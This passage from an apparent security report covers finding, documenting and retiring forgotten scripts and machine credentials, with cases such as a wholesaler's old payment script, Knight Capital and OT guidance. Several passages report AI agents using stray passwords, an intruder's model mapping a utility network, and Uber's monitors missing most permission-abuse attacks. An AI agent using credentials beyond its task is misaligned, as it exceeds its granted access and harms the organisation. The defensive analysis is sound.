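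The 76% probably includes some agents that people still need, because an agent that runs once a quarter has been idle for more than 60 days about a third of the time. The 180-day figure is more reliable because a quarterly agent that is running normally is never idle that long. O'Reilly also cites a survey of 383 security leaders by Oasis Security, another identity security vendor, and the Cloud Security Alliance, in which 78% had no formal policy for creating or removing AI identities.

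### Several incomplete lists

A company has to know who its employees are to pay them, but it has no such reason to keep a list of its scripts. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that organisations create accounts for programs outside the process for staff who join, move or leave, so nobody's departure triggers a review of those accounts. Whoever builds the inventory has to work from records that other people keep for other reasons. Most of these records would reveal part of the wholesaler's old payment script.

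| Source | What it would reveal | What it would leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Account directory | A service account with wide access to two systems | What the account is for, and any account created inside an application |
| Job scheduler | A nightly job, now switched off | Anything that people or other programs start directly |
| Code and settings files | The script, its file format and its password | Whether anybody still needs the script |
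| Network traffic | Nothing, because the script no longer runs | Every idle system |
| Login records | The last login, if the records go back far enough | Jobs that run less often than the records cover |
| Invoices and contracts | The bank's charge for collecting a file each night | Programs that cost nothing to keep |
| Former staff | Why the account has so much access | Whatever changed after they left |

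The account directory is a sensible place to start because it shows what each account can reach. In Veza's data, 2,188 machine accounts, about 0.01% of the total, controlled 80% of cloud resources. A small company could review its most powerful accounts in a few days. The account name links the directory to the settings file and the database's login records, since it appears in all three. Mismatches between these sources are worth following up. If a script uses an account that the directory does not list, the account probably exists only inside an application.

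Talking to former staff can save a lot of reading. For example, the engineer who wrote a payment script could explain in five minutes why an administrator widened its permissions, when no file records the reason.

The overlap between two searches gives a rough estimate of how many jobs both missed. Suppose the wholesaler finds 60 automated jobs through its account directory and 50 by searching its code, with 30 on both lists. It has found 80 different jobs. The code search found half of the 60 jobs in the directory. If it also found half of all jobs, there are about 100 in total, and both searches missed about 20. This calculation assumes that being on one list does not make a job more likely to be on the other. Forgotten jobs tend to be missing from both, so the true total is probably higher.

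Banerjee (2026) argues in *We are Fixing the Wrong Problem in Non-Human Identity Security* that starting with an inventory is already obsolete. Modern cloud systems create credentials that last for seconds or minutes, too briefly for anyone to list, so he wants companies to monitor where programs are using their access in real time. Banerjee works for Saviynt, which sells identity software. His argument is sound for short-lived credentials, but these rarely become leftovers because they soon expire. He also mentions login details at the Internet Archive that sat unused for nearly two years before attackers exploited them. Monitoring use could not have revealed them during that time.

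### A record for the payment script

Once the wholesaler has found the script, it needs one entry that a stranger could understand.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Owner | None since the engineer left. The head of finance systems is responsible for now. |
| Purpose | Each night at two, it wrote approved invoices to a payment file for the bank. The new accounting package now does this. |
| Credential | One service account. Its password is in a settings file beside the script and has no expiry date. |
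| Reach | It can read the whole accounting database and write to every folder on the payments server, including the one the bank collects from. |
| Last use | The newest file in the old format dates from the night before somebody switched off the schedule. |
| Dependencies | A weekly purchasing report used the payment file. Nobody has found any others. Old backups still contain the schedule. |
| Effect of stopping it | The schedule is already off, and that broke the purchasing report. Nobody has tested what happens if the account stops working. |

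Each entry also needs a date and a note of how somebody checked it. Without the note, a reader can't tell whether "Nobody has found any others" means that an engineer searched for a week or that nobody looked.

The record of what an automation can access has to come from the system's permission settings, because people's memories are unreliable. A firmware developer told Demir and colleagues that an exposed key could only read public code, then checked and found that it gave full access to the code for a radio transmitter used in drones and toys. PocketOS had also underestimated what its token could access.

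The last field is usually the hardest to fill in, and leaving it empty helps old credentials stay in use. According to ITPro's *Agent identity governance can't keeping up with adoption rates*, 92% of organisations in a SANS Institute survey did not replace machine credentials every 90 days, often because they feared breaking a service account. ITPro does not give the sample size. Sophos' *The State of Identity Security 2026* surveyed 5,000 IT and security leaders and found that only 34% of organisations regularly replaced or audited such credentials. Sophos sells security products, but respondents had little reason to make their own employers look careless.

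Banerjee suggests asking who could shut the account down immediately. At the wholesaler, that person would be the administrator, not the head of finance systems, so the record should name both.

### Jobs that logs miss

The simplest way to find out whether a script is still in use is to check whether it has run recently. This works well for nightly jobs but badly for rare ones. If a job runs every P days and the logs cover W days, where W is smaller than P, the chance that the logs include a run is W/P.

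Logs that cover W days can miss a job that runs every P days if W is less than P. The logs then contain at most one run. If they start at a random point in the job's schedule, the chance that they contain a run is W/P, because a run falls within the logged period for W out of every P possible starting points. If W is at least P, the logs always contain a run.

| The job runs every | Chance that 90 days of logs include a run |
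|---|---|
| 30 days | 100% |
| 91 days | 99% |
| 182 days | 49% |
| 365 days | 25% |

Ninety days of logs have about a one in four chance of including a yearly job. A company with ten yearly jobs would find two or three of them on average, but it might find nearly all or none, because such jobs tend to cluster around the end of the financial year. Logs that cover that period are much more useful than logs from three months chosen at random.

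A gap in the logs is also weaker evidence than it seems that a script is no longer needed. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 20% chance that an old script is a yearly job somebody still needs, and an 80% chance that it is no longer used. After 90 days without a run, the chance that somebody needs it falls only to about 16%. Veza calls an account dormant after 90 days without activity, so the account behind a yearly job would count as dormant for about nine months of every year.

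Keeping service account login records for 13 months would solve most of this, and the records take up little space. The dates on a job's output files often go back further than the logs. The formula does not help with code that runs only when something unusual happens. Knight's Power Peg had no schedule and had been out of use for nine years, so even several years of logs might not have shown it.

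### Pumps and controllers

Industrial sites need an inventory even more than offices do, because their equipment stays in service longer and many people work on it over the years. Even in ordinary IT, many organisations lack one. IT Brew's *NCSC and CISA offer guidance* (2025) cites a Ponemon Institute survey in which 42% of 620 IT and security practitioners reported having an asset inventory programme.

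The US cyber security agency, CISA, published *Foundations for OT Cybersecurity* on 13 August 2025 with the EPA, the NSA, the FBI and foreign partners. This guidance for industrial sites is mainly about listing equipment. Operators first decide what the inventory should cover and why. They then identify each item, record its details and sort the items into categories (a taxonomy) that make the list usable, for example by grouping the controllers that the water supply depends on. After that they have to manage the data and update it as equipment arrives, changes and leaves.

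The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and its partners followed in September with *Maintaining a definitive view of your Operational Technology (OT) Architecture*, which recommends a "definitive record" of the whole system that staff update with every change. The record covers the items in the system, the connections between them, and the outside companies that have access.

The British approach is more useful for forgotten links. At the Monterrey water utility, a record of connections would have shown that the gateway joined the office to the industrial systems, which made it an attractive target for the intruder's model. An equipment list might have shown it as one server among many.

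A full record can take a long time, so NCSC (2025) suggests which systems to record first. The criteria are how much a failure would affect the business or the country, whether an outside company has a connection (especially one that can change settings or control the process directly), and how many links the system has to services whose security the operator does not control. The NCSC also wants OT and IT staff to build the record together, which should make each group less likely to assume that the other looks after the gateway.

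The record also helps operators judge whether they could isolate a system in an emergency. In its guidance on connecting industrial systems, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) tells operators to ask whether a new link would make isolation harder, which they cannot answer without knowing the existing links. Colonial's staff faced a similar question on the morning of the ransomware attack and chose to stop the pipeline.

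Methods used to find equipment on office networks can be dangerous in a plant. A typical scanning tool sends messages to every address on a network and identifies each machine from its reply. Many old controllers have little memory and were tested only with the traffic their makers expected. A flood of messages, or even one in an unfamiliar format, can make such a controller freeze or restart, which may stop a pump that it runs.

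Searching a network for active addresses can disrupt the machines connected to it. David Duggan's *Penetration Testing of Industrial Control Systems* (2005), a report for the US government's Sandia National Laboratories, describes a simple search of this kind that made a nine-foot robotic arm swing 180 degrees. Another search halted a chip-making system and ruined $50,000 worth of silicon wafers.

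Passive monitoring is safer because the device listens to a copy of the network's traffic and works out what is connected without sending anything. IT Brew lists it among the processes an operator might choose under the NCSC's guidance. But it has the same weakness as the logs, since 90 days of listening will probably miss a standby controller that communicates only during a yearly test. Somebody still has to walk round the site, open the cabinets and compare what is there with the drawings.

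### Financial firms in the EU

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since 17 January 2025, requires most financial firms in the European Union, including banks, insurers and investment firms, to identify and document the business functions that depend on IT, the systems that support those functions, and how the systems depend on one another. Firms must update this inventory periodically and after every major change. DORA also requires a separate register of contracts with outside IT suppliers, which supervisors can ask to see.

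Detailed rules from 2024 require the record of each system to include its owner, the business functions it supports, its links to other systems, whether it is exposed to outside networks and when the supplier's support ends. Firms must also record how quickly they need the system back after a failure, which is close to recording what would happen if it stopped.

DORA requires all but the smallest firms to conduct a specific risk assessment of their legacy systems at least once a year, and before and after connecting new technology to them. This is more direct than the US Market Access Rule, which does not mention old code. But DORA defines a legacy system as one that is outdated or unsupported and "still in use". Power Peg was no longer in use, so a firm could assess every system that meets this definition without examining similar code. The general inventory would cover the servers that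 hold such code, but not necessarily each function installed on them.

DORA does not cover a wholesaler, even if it covers the wholesaler's bank. The bank might have a complete record of the service that collects payment files but not know about the wholesaler's old script that could create such a file.

### The OWASP list

Organisations that DORA doesn't cover can use OWASP's 2025 list of the top ten risks for non-human identities (the accounts, keys and tokens that programs use). The list is voluntary guidance and doesn't explain how to build an inventory. A record like the one for the payment script would reveal most of these risks if people filled it in honestly.

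| OWASP risk | What to look for in the record |
|---|---|
| 1. Improper offboarding | No owner, or no recent use, while the credential still works |
| 2. Secret leakage | Copies of the credential in code, chat or shared files |
| 3. Vulnerable third-party identity | An outside company's program that has access |
| 4. Insecure authentication | An outdated or weak way of logging in |
| 5. Overprivileged identity | More reach than the purpose requires |
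| 6. Insecure cloud deployment | A fixed key in the system that installs new software |
| 7. Long-lived secrets | No expiry date, or one far in the future |
| 8. Poor isolation of environments | A test account that also works on live systems |
| 9. Reuse of an identity | Several programs that depend on one account |
| 10. Human use of a program's identity | Logins at times when the program does not run |

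The wholesaler's service account has at least the first, fifth and seventh problems. Microsoft's old test application had the eighth, and the shared login in OpenAI's package store had the ninth.

GitGuardian has counted some of these problems among customers of its product for managing machine accounts, using its own rules based on the OWASP list. Secrets past their expiry or replacement date made up 60.4% of the breaches of these rules that it flagged. Another 17% were secrets leaked inside the company, 15.6% were duplicates and 5.2% were public leaks. These are shares of the problems found, so they do not show how many accounts had a problem. The product may also be better at detecting an old date than at judging whether an account has more access than it needs.

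### Using AI to document old code

Filling in the "purpose" field for hundreds of old scripts would take people months, but an AI agent could draft the entries in a day or two. AI can now also help companies that have lost a program's source code, the version people can read, and have only the finished program that the computer runs. In October 2026, 404 Media's *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* reported that hobbyists were using AI to rebuild the source code of commercial games from the finished programs, which used to take teams of volunteers years.

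Games are well suited to decompilation by AI agents because software can automatically check the rebuilt program against the original, as TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* (2026) explains. An agent can keep correcting its version until the two match. Business software can be harder to check if it relies on a database or bank connection that no longer exists.

AI-written documentation can still be wrong, and comparing several models' summaries, as Colombo and colleagues do, will not catch a mistake that all the summaries share. The wholesaler can use a better test because it still has the script's old payment files. Staff could give the model only its own description of the script and one night's invoices, ask it to predict the payment file, and compare the prediction with the file the bank received. If the two differ, the description is wrong or incomplete. Staff could repeat this for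 a hundred nights, including month ends and days with refunds, without running the script.

Even a perfect description of the code would leave gaps in the record. The script contains no reference to the purchasing report, because a colleague built the report later without telling anyone. It also contains no reason for the account's permission to write to every folder. A model might invent a sensible reason, such as a plan to add more payment types, when someone actually granted the access to meet a Friday deadline. An entry written by a model should therefore separate what the code does from guesses about why, and include the name of the person who checked it.

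At Knight, a model could have helped most after 2005 by writing a new description of Power Peg from the code, which could have revealed the missing check. A model can reread the code after every change, which people almost never do.

The agent reading the files is also a risk, because it needs access to the places where old passwords are stored and may copy the passwords into its notes. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* identified 520 skills with credential leaks. In 75.8% of them, credentials appeared in logs or printed output that was then added to the model's context. An agent compiling an inventory could likewise leave another copy of the passwords in its session logs. Giving the agent a copy of the files with the passwords removed would prevent most of this.

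### The inventory as a target

A complete inventory would also help an intruder. It lists the most powerful accounts, the ones nobody watches and the machines they can reach.

Criminals already look for this kind of material. In October 2025 a group called Crimson Collective took 570 gigabytes of data from the consulting arm of Red Hat, a software company, according to GitGuardian. The data included reports on clients' systems, with network details, VPN settings and credentials. The theft affected about 800 organisations, and the attackers claimed to have used the credentials to get into clients' systems.

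To guard against theft, the NCSC's guidance encourages operators to show the map of their systems only to people who need it, Out-Law reports. This protects them less if an intruder can easily draw the same map, and AI has made that easier. At Monterrey, a model identified the gateway within hours of the break-in, apparently without using the utility's records. If a company avoids writing an inventory because it fears theft, an intruder may soon know more about its network than it does.

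The Red Hat files were especially dangerous because they contained working credentials alongside the descriptions. An inventory does not need credentials. The payment script's record lists which file holds the password but not the password itself, so a thief who copied the record would still have to get into the payments server to get the password.

Restricting access to the inventory too tightly makes faults harder to fix. If only two security managers can open it, an engineer dealing with a fault at three in the morning cannot find out what an unfamiliar script does. Knight's engineers needed that information within minutes. A reasonable compromise is to let staff on duty look up one system at a time and to raise an alert if anyone tries to download the whole list.

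Showing individual entries to the company's own AI agents might also help. In Anthropic's reruns, a clear message prohibiting access stopped Opus 4.7 completely. A note beside the old settings file that names the account's owner and forbids other uses might have a similar effect. Nobody has published a test of this with ordinary office work, and an intruder's agent would have no reason to obey the note.

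## Limiting and retiring forgotten automation

A well-behaved agent may leave the password alone if it finds a warning beside the old payment script. But to stop other agents, the wholesaler has to limit what the password gives access to. If it has found 80 of about 100 automated jobs, it also needs protection that covers the 20 it hasn't found.

### Less access, for less time

If an administrator limited the service account to the few tables and one folder that the payment script needs, an agent with the password could no longer read the rest of the accounting database or change other folders on the payments server. The agent could still create a false payment, because the script needs access to the folder the bank collects from.

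The payments server has a list of accounts that may write to the folder, and the administrator can also reduce that list to the new accounting package's account. This blocks every old script that might write a payment file, including any that the inventory missed. It could also break a job that somebody still needs, so it makes sense to check first which accounts have written there in the past year.

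A credential with an expiry date stops working even if everyone has forgotten it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend credentials that expire as soon as the job is complete. If the payment script had requested a new ten-minute password each night, a leftover copy would have been useless for more than 99% of the day. But the script would still have needed a way to prove that it was allowed to request one, and an agent on the same server might have used that too.

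The main objection to expiring credentials is that an essential job can stop when nobody knows how to renew them. The payment script shows that this risk is serious. It kept paying suppliers for two years after its engineer left. A password with a 90-day limit would have expired within three months of her departure, and the failure might have gone unnoticed until an unpaid supplier called.

Automatic renewal would prevent that, but it would also let an abandoned job keep its access indefinitely. A reasonable compromise is to renew access automatically each year, provided a named person confirms that the job is still needed. Reminders should go to a whole team. If nobody replies, the administrator can disable the account on a weekday morning, when staff are there to turn it back on.

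### Where a credential works and who uses it

A chip that never releases its keys can tie a credential to one computer, so an intruder who copied the wholesaler's settings file to a laptop would gain nothing. Like other key-based credentials, such a credential offers much less protection against an agent already running on the payments server.

Giving each agent a separate identity lets administrators limit one agent without affecting anything else. The disk-checking agent would log in under its own name, with no right to open the payments folder. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend keeping a register of approved agents and refusing any agent or key that is not on it. But if the agent logs in with the old password, the server identifies it only as the service account. Separate identities therefore work best when agents cannot access old passwords.

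Goel tested the simplest way to achieve this, which is to remove secrets from the environment where the agent runs. The agent had accessed secrets in every earlier run. After the change, it accessed none in ten runs and completed its task every time. Ten runs are too few to establish that the rate is zero, since a true rate of 25% would still produce ten clean runs about 6% of the time. The result is convincing anyway, because an agent cannot read a password that has been removed from its environment. Filtering malicious instructions out of files was less effective, and the agent still behaved unsafely in five of ten runs, down from nine.

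### Barriers between networks

Network separation limits which machines can connect to each other. If the payments server accepts connections only from the accounting system and the bank, an agent on an office laptop cannot use the old password on that server. This also protects scripts that nobody has listed. Network separation does not stop an agent on the payments server itself, or harm that passes through a permitted connection.

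CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), written with other US government departments, warns that intruders can use credentials shared between office and industrial networks to move from one to the other.

A stricter option is a one-way link, which lets an industrial site send readings to the office but lets nothing back in. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written with eight other agencies, recommends sending data out of the industrial network to AI systems without giving them standing access to that network. With such a link at Monterrey, a correct password guess could have exposed readings but not given the intruder control of any pumps. But a one-way link also prevents engineers from adjusting equipment from their desks.

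At the wholesaler, a one-way link could send the purchasing department a copy of each night's payments, so the department's report would not need access to the server. The link would not stop a false payment, because payments go out to the bank and the link has to allow outgoing data.

### Limits, delays and approvals

Suppose the wholesaler usually pays out $40,000 a night and asks its bank to hold any night's payments that total more than $60,000. If the old script sent a second copy of the night's file, the total would reach $80,000 and the bank would hold the payments. But an intruder who knew the limit could add $20,000 to a normal night's payments without exceeding it, or $200,000 over ten nights. A check for invoices the wholesaler has already paid would catch an accidental copy of any size, but not an invented invoice.

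These checks have to run at the bank or in the last step before it, because the old script writes straight to the folder and bypasses the accounting package. They also have to be able to stop a payment, unlike the limit at Knight.

Delayed deletion protects records. If the disk-checking agent deleted the payments folder to free space, a 48-hour delay like Railway's would let staff restore it. The delay would not help if the agent overwrote the files instead, or if nobody noticed in time. The disk would also stay full during the delay, so the agent might delete something else. A bank can similarly hold the first payment to any new recipient for a day.

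Human approval can catch things that automatic limits miss. If the head of finance had to release every payment file, a person would at least see any file that came from a forgotten script. But there might be 250 files a year, nearly all correct, and a false one would look much like the rest. Goel rates approval as the most secure option for sensitive operations, but warns that people tire of it and that it makes agents slower and less independent.

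The objection that approvals become routine is a good reason to ask for fewer of them. The wholesaler could require approval only for a new recipient, changed bank details or an unusually large total. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that the people who design or run the system, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval, such as system resets and the deletion of critical records. They also recommend holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it.

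### The Agent Authenticator

Ganesan, an independent researcher, combined several of these measures in the *Agent Authenticator* design, published in November 2026. The paper examines five incidents from 2025 and 2026 involving coding agents or developers' credentials and identifies four recurring failures. All four could occur at the wholesaler if it put an agent on the payments server.

| Failure | At the wholesaler | Proposed remedy |
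|---|---|---|
| The agent can read secrets | Any program that can open the settings file can use the password | Keep keys in secure hardware that the agent cannot read |
| The safeguards are inside the agent | A written instruction tells the agent to avoid the payments folder | Have a separate program check each request |
| The scope is excessive | The account can read the whole database and its password never expires | Limit each agent to listed services and actions until a set date |
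| Attribution is missing | The log shows the service account, whoever used it | Keep a signed record of the agent and the person who authorised it |

Ganesan starts with the passkey, which replaces a password with a key that works for only one website. An agent cannot use a passkey without a person, because each use needs a human gesture, such as a fingerprint. In the new design, a separate program called the authenticator holds the agent's keys. A person uses their own passkey to sign a "mandate", which states what the agent may do, with which services and until when.

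Before the agent acts, the software running it identifies the service from the live connection, so a misled model cannot substitute a false one. The authenticator checks the request against the mandate. For a high-risk action, it also sends a summary to the person's phone for approval, which covers only that action. The authenticator then signs the request. The service checks the signature and issues a short-lived token that works only with the agent's key. If the mandate allows it, the agent can pass some of its authority to another agent, but never more than it has.

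Ganesan has not built a full version of the design, but evaluated it by judging what it would have done in the five incidents, and concluded that it would have blocked three and contained two. This suggests the design addresses real causes, but the paper has no measurements of its speed, its cost or how carefully people would read the approval requests. Ganesan also chose the incidents to illustrate different failures, so the results do not provide a success rate.

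The design also does not protect against an attacker with administrator rights on a developer's computer. Most desktop operating systems cannot prove which program requested a signature, so another program on the same machine might be able to pose as the agent.

The design protects only credentials that someone has moved into it, which is its biggest gap for forgotten automation. In one of the five incidents, malicious software packages stole 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines, using AI tools already installed there to search for secrets. Ganesan counts this attack as blocked because the design leaves no credentials on the disk to steal. But the wholesaler's old password would still be in its settings file, because nobody moves the credentials of a script they have forgotten.

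### Catching credentials in agent sessions

A company can also check for credentials in the text that staff send to agents. In *ADR*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) describe a monitoring system at Uber, where nearly all of them worked. In more than ten months of use, it spread to over 7,200 computers and came to process more than 10,000 agent sessions a day. It found hundreds of credentials that had accidentally left the company's network. The system raised too many alerts for people to review, and the alerts often came too late to keep the credentials private.

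Uber therefore added a check that runs before a prompt reaches Cursor or Claude Code. The check uses no AI. It looks for text that matches the format of known keys or is random enough to be a secret, and can block the prompt if it finds any. Across hundreds of thousands of sessions, it flagged 212 different strings, of which 206 were real credentials, a precision of 97.2%.

Li and colleagues do not report how many credentials the check missed, and its 97.2% precision would be the same whether it missed few or many. If the sessions contained 250 real credentials, it caught 82% of them, but if they contained 2,000, it caught only about 10%. The check probably misses many ordinary passwords, which have no standard format and may not look random.

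The check examines prompts, so it may also miss a password that an agent finds in a file halfway through a task. At the wholesaler, it might stop an employee from pasting a key into a chat, but it would do little about an agent that found the old settings file by itself.

Uber's wider monitoring system, which uses language models to look for many kinds of attack, was much less precise. Analysts judged 49% of its alerts to be false. Another 17% were real but harmless, mostly from Uber's own security testers, and 34% were real problems. On the researchers' own benchmark, the system raised no false alarms and detected 28 of 42 attacks, but it detected only one of the five that involved abuse of permissions, the category closest to an agent using a password it has found.

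### Official advice on agents and industrial AI

On 1 May, CISA (2026) announced guidance on AI agents from six agencies, including the Australian Signals Directorate. It advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access to sensitive data or critical systems. An organisation should start an agent with limited access, extend that access in stages, and set the agent to stop and ask a person when it is uncertain. The organisation should also consider whether it could simply drop a repetitive task.

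One of the guidance's scenarios resembles the wholesaler's situation. An organisation gives a purchasing agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only when it first installs the agent. An attacker then takes over a minor tool that the agent uses and can alter contracts and approve payments without triggering an alert.

The advice to keep to low-risk tasks is sound, but the wholesaler should judge a task's risk by everything the agent can reach, not by the task's description alone. For example, an agent given the harmless-sounding task of finding out why the payments server's disk is full can also reach a working password there.

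An item in the guidance's appendix is more useful for old systems. It advises organisations to add a component only if its owner fully understands it and any processes it may trigger. Taken strictly, this would keep agents off the payments server until somebody had worked out what the old script does.

CISA and its partners wrote in December 2025 that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial systems. They expect such models to be used mainly on the office side, possibly with data exported from the plant. Where AI controls equipment, they want a person involved, because a problem can escalate before operators notice it. They also recommend testing AI systems away from live equipment first and logging their decisions under a separate identity.

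CISA and other US departments issued guidance in April 2026 on zero trust, the principle that a system should check every request, even one from inside the network. They consider it "neither reasonable nor feasible" to apply the usual office version everywhere in a plant.

In January 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate published advice on new industrial connections, which includes making a senior person responsible for the risk of each one. Operators could sensibly do the same for old gateways. All this guidance is voluntary, and none of it measures how much each precaution reduces the risk, so a small company with time for only two or three precautions gets little help in choosing them.

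### An order for retirement

The agencies' guidance does not specify an order for retiring old automation. The sequence below is based on what went wrong in the earlier cases and lets staff find most mistakes while they are still easy to correct.

1. Find an owner. Someone needs the authority to turn the script off and deal with complaints. At the wholesaler, that is the head of finance systems, working with the administrator who controls the account.
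2. Observe. The administrator sets an alert for any login by the service account or any new file in the old format. The head of finance systems asks the bank and other departments what they still use. A month is enough for a first look, provided that it includes the end-of-month accounts.
3. Restrict. The administrator removes the permissions that the script never needed, such as access to the rest of the database. This reduces the possible damage with little risk of breaking anything.
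4. Disable reversibly. The administrator disables the account but keeps its settings, and moves the script to an archive. The password stops working immediately, but the administrator can restore the account within minutes.
5. Wait through a full business cycle. For a financial job, that means at least a year and a few extra weeks. The alert stays on, because an attempted login means that somebody still needs the job or that someone has found the password.
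6. Revoke and delete. The administrator permanently cancels the credential, then deletes the account, the settings file and the script, and records this in the inventory.

The password stops working at the fourth step, so the company can wait a year without leaving the password usable. If a credential has already leaked, the administrator should disable the account first, then deal with whatever breaks. An AI agent could help with the observation, but a person should approve the deletion.

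Staff should cancel the credential before deleting the script. If they delete the script first, the credential will still work, and they will have lost the best evidence of what the credential was for. They should also check for the script after restoring any old backup.

Unused code inside a larger program has no account to disable, so engineers can instead remove it from the live servers and keep a copy elsewhere until the waiting period ends. They should also check that the code is gone from every server before reusing its name or settings. Knight Capital did not do this before reusing Power Peg's flag.

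### A tested way back

Disabling a system reversibly is safe only if the company can restore it quickly enough. Restoring a system quickly is harder in a plant than in an office, because equipment that runs continuously leaves few chances for testing, as CISA and the other US departments point out. If an old gateway turns out to carry a signal that a pump needs, the operator may have only minutes to reconnect the gateway.

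CISA and its partners advise operators to record a known good state so they can tell when to restore a system from backup. Any process that uses AI should be able to go back to older automation or manual control. They also warn that staff who rely on AI may lose the skills to run equipment by hand. Colonial Pipeline was already short of people with those skills in 2021, so a manual fallback needs regular practice as well as written instructions.

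Operators may also need to disconnect a whole site in an emergency. *Secure Connectivity for Operational Technology*, a summary of British guidance by the law firm Alston & Bird, recommends an isolation plan that fits the organisation's plans for keeping its services running. Operators may need to wait longer before deletion too. A standby pump might run only during a flood, so a year without activity does not prove that its controller is unnecessary.

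Restoring a financial system's software can be easier than recovering the money. If the wholesaler restored its payments server from last week's backup, the server might treat last week's invoices as unpaid and send the payments again. The wholesaler needs a separate record of completed payments, and staff must compare it with the restored system before the bank collects anything.

Staff can practise a restore on an isolated copy that writes to a folder the bank does not read. The test should use current invoices, because a version that worked last year may mishandle today's data. Knight's rollback failed for that reason. Staff should also time the test. If a restore takes four hours and the bank collects the files at 3 a.m., they need to know by 11 p.m. that something is wrong.

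### When replacement costs too much

The payment script can be retired without buying a replacement, because the new accounting package already does the same job. Retiring it would take perhaps a few days' work, spread over a year. Cost is a much stronger objection when obsolete equipment is still in use, because replacing it takes money that a company may need more urgently elsewhere. The NCSC's *Secure Connectivity Principles for Operational Technology (OT)* points out that such equipment is common in industrial networks.

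A water company may reasonably keep a 20-year-old controller for another five years if replacing it means closing a treatment works. In the meantime, it can put the controller on a separate network, send its readings out through a one-way link and keep AI agents away from it. It should also set a date to review the decision, because temporary arrangements can easily become permanent, as the payment script's permissions did.

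Even if each of the wholesaler's 100 jobs took only two days to investigate, one person would need 200 working days, or most of a year. It makes sense to start with jobs that can move money or delete records. The payment limit at the bank and the restrictions on the payments server take much less time to set up and would also cover jobs that nobody has found yet.
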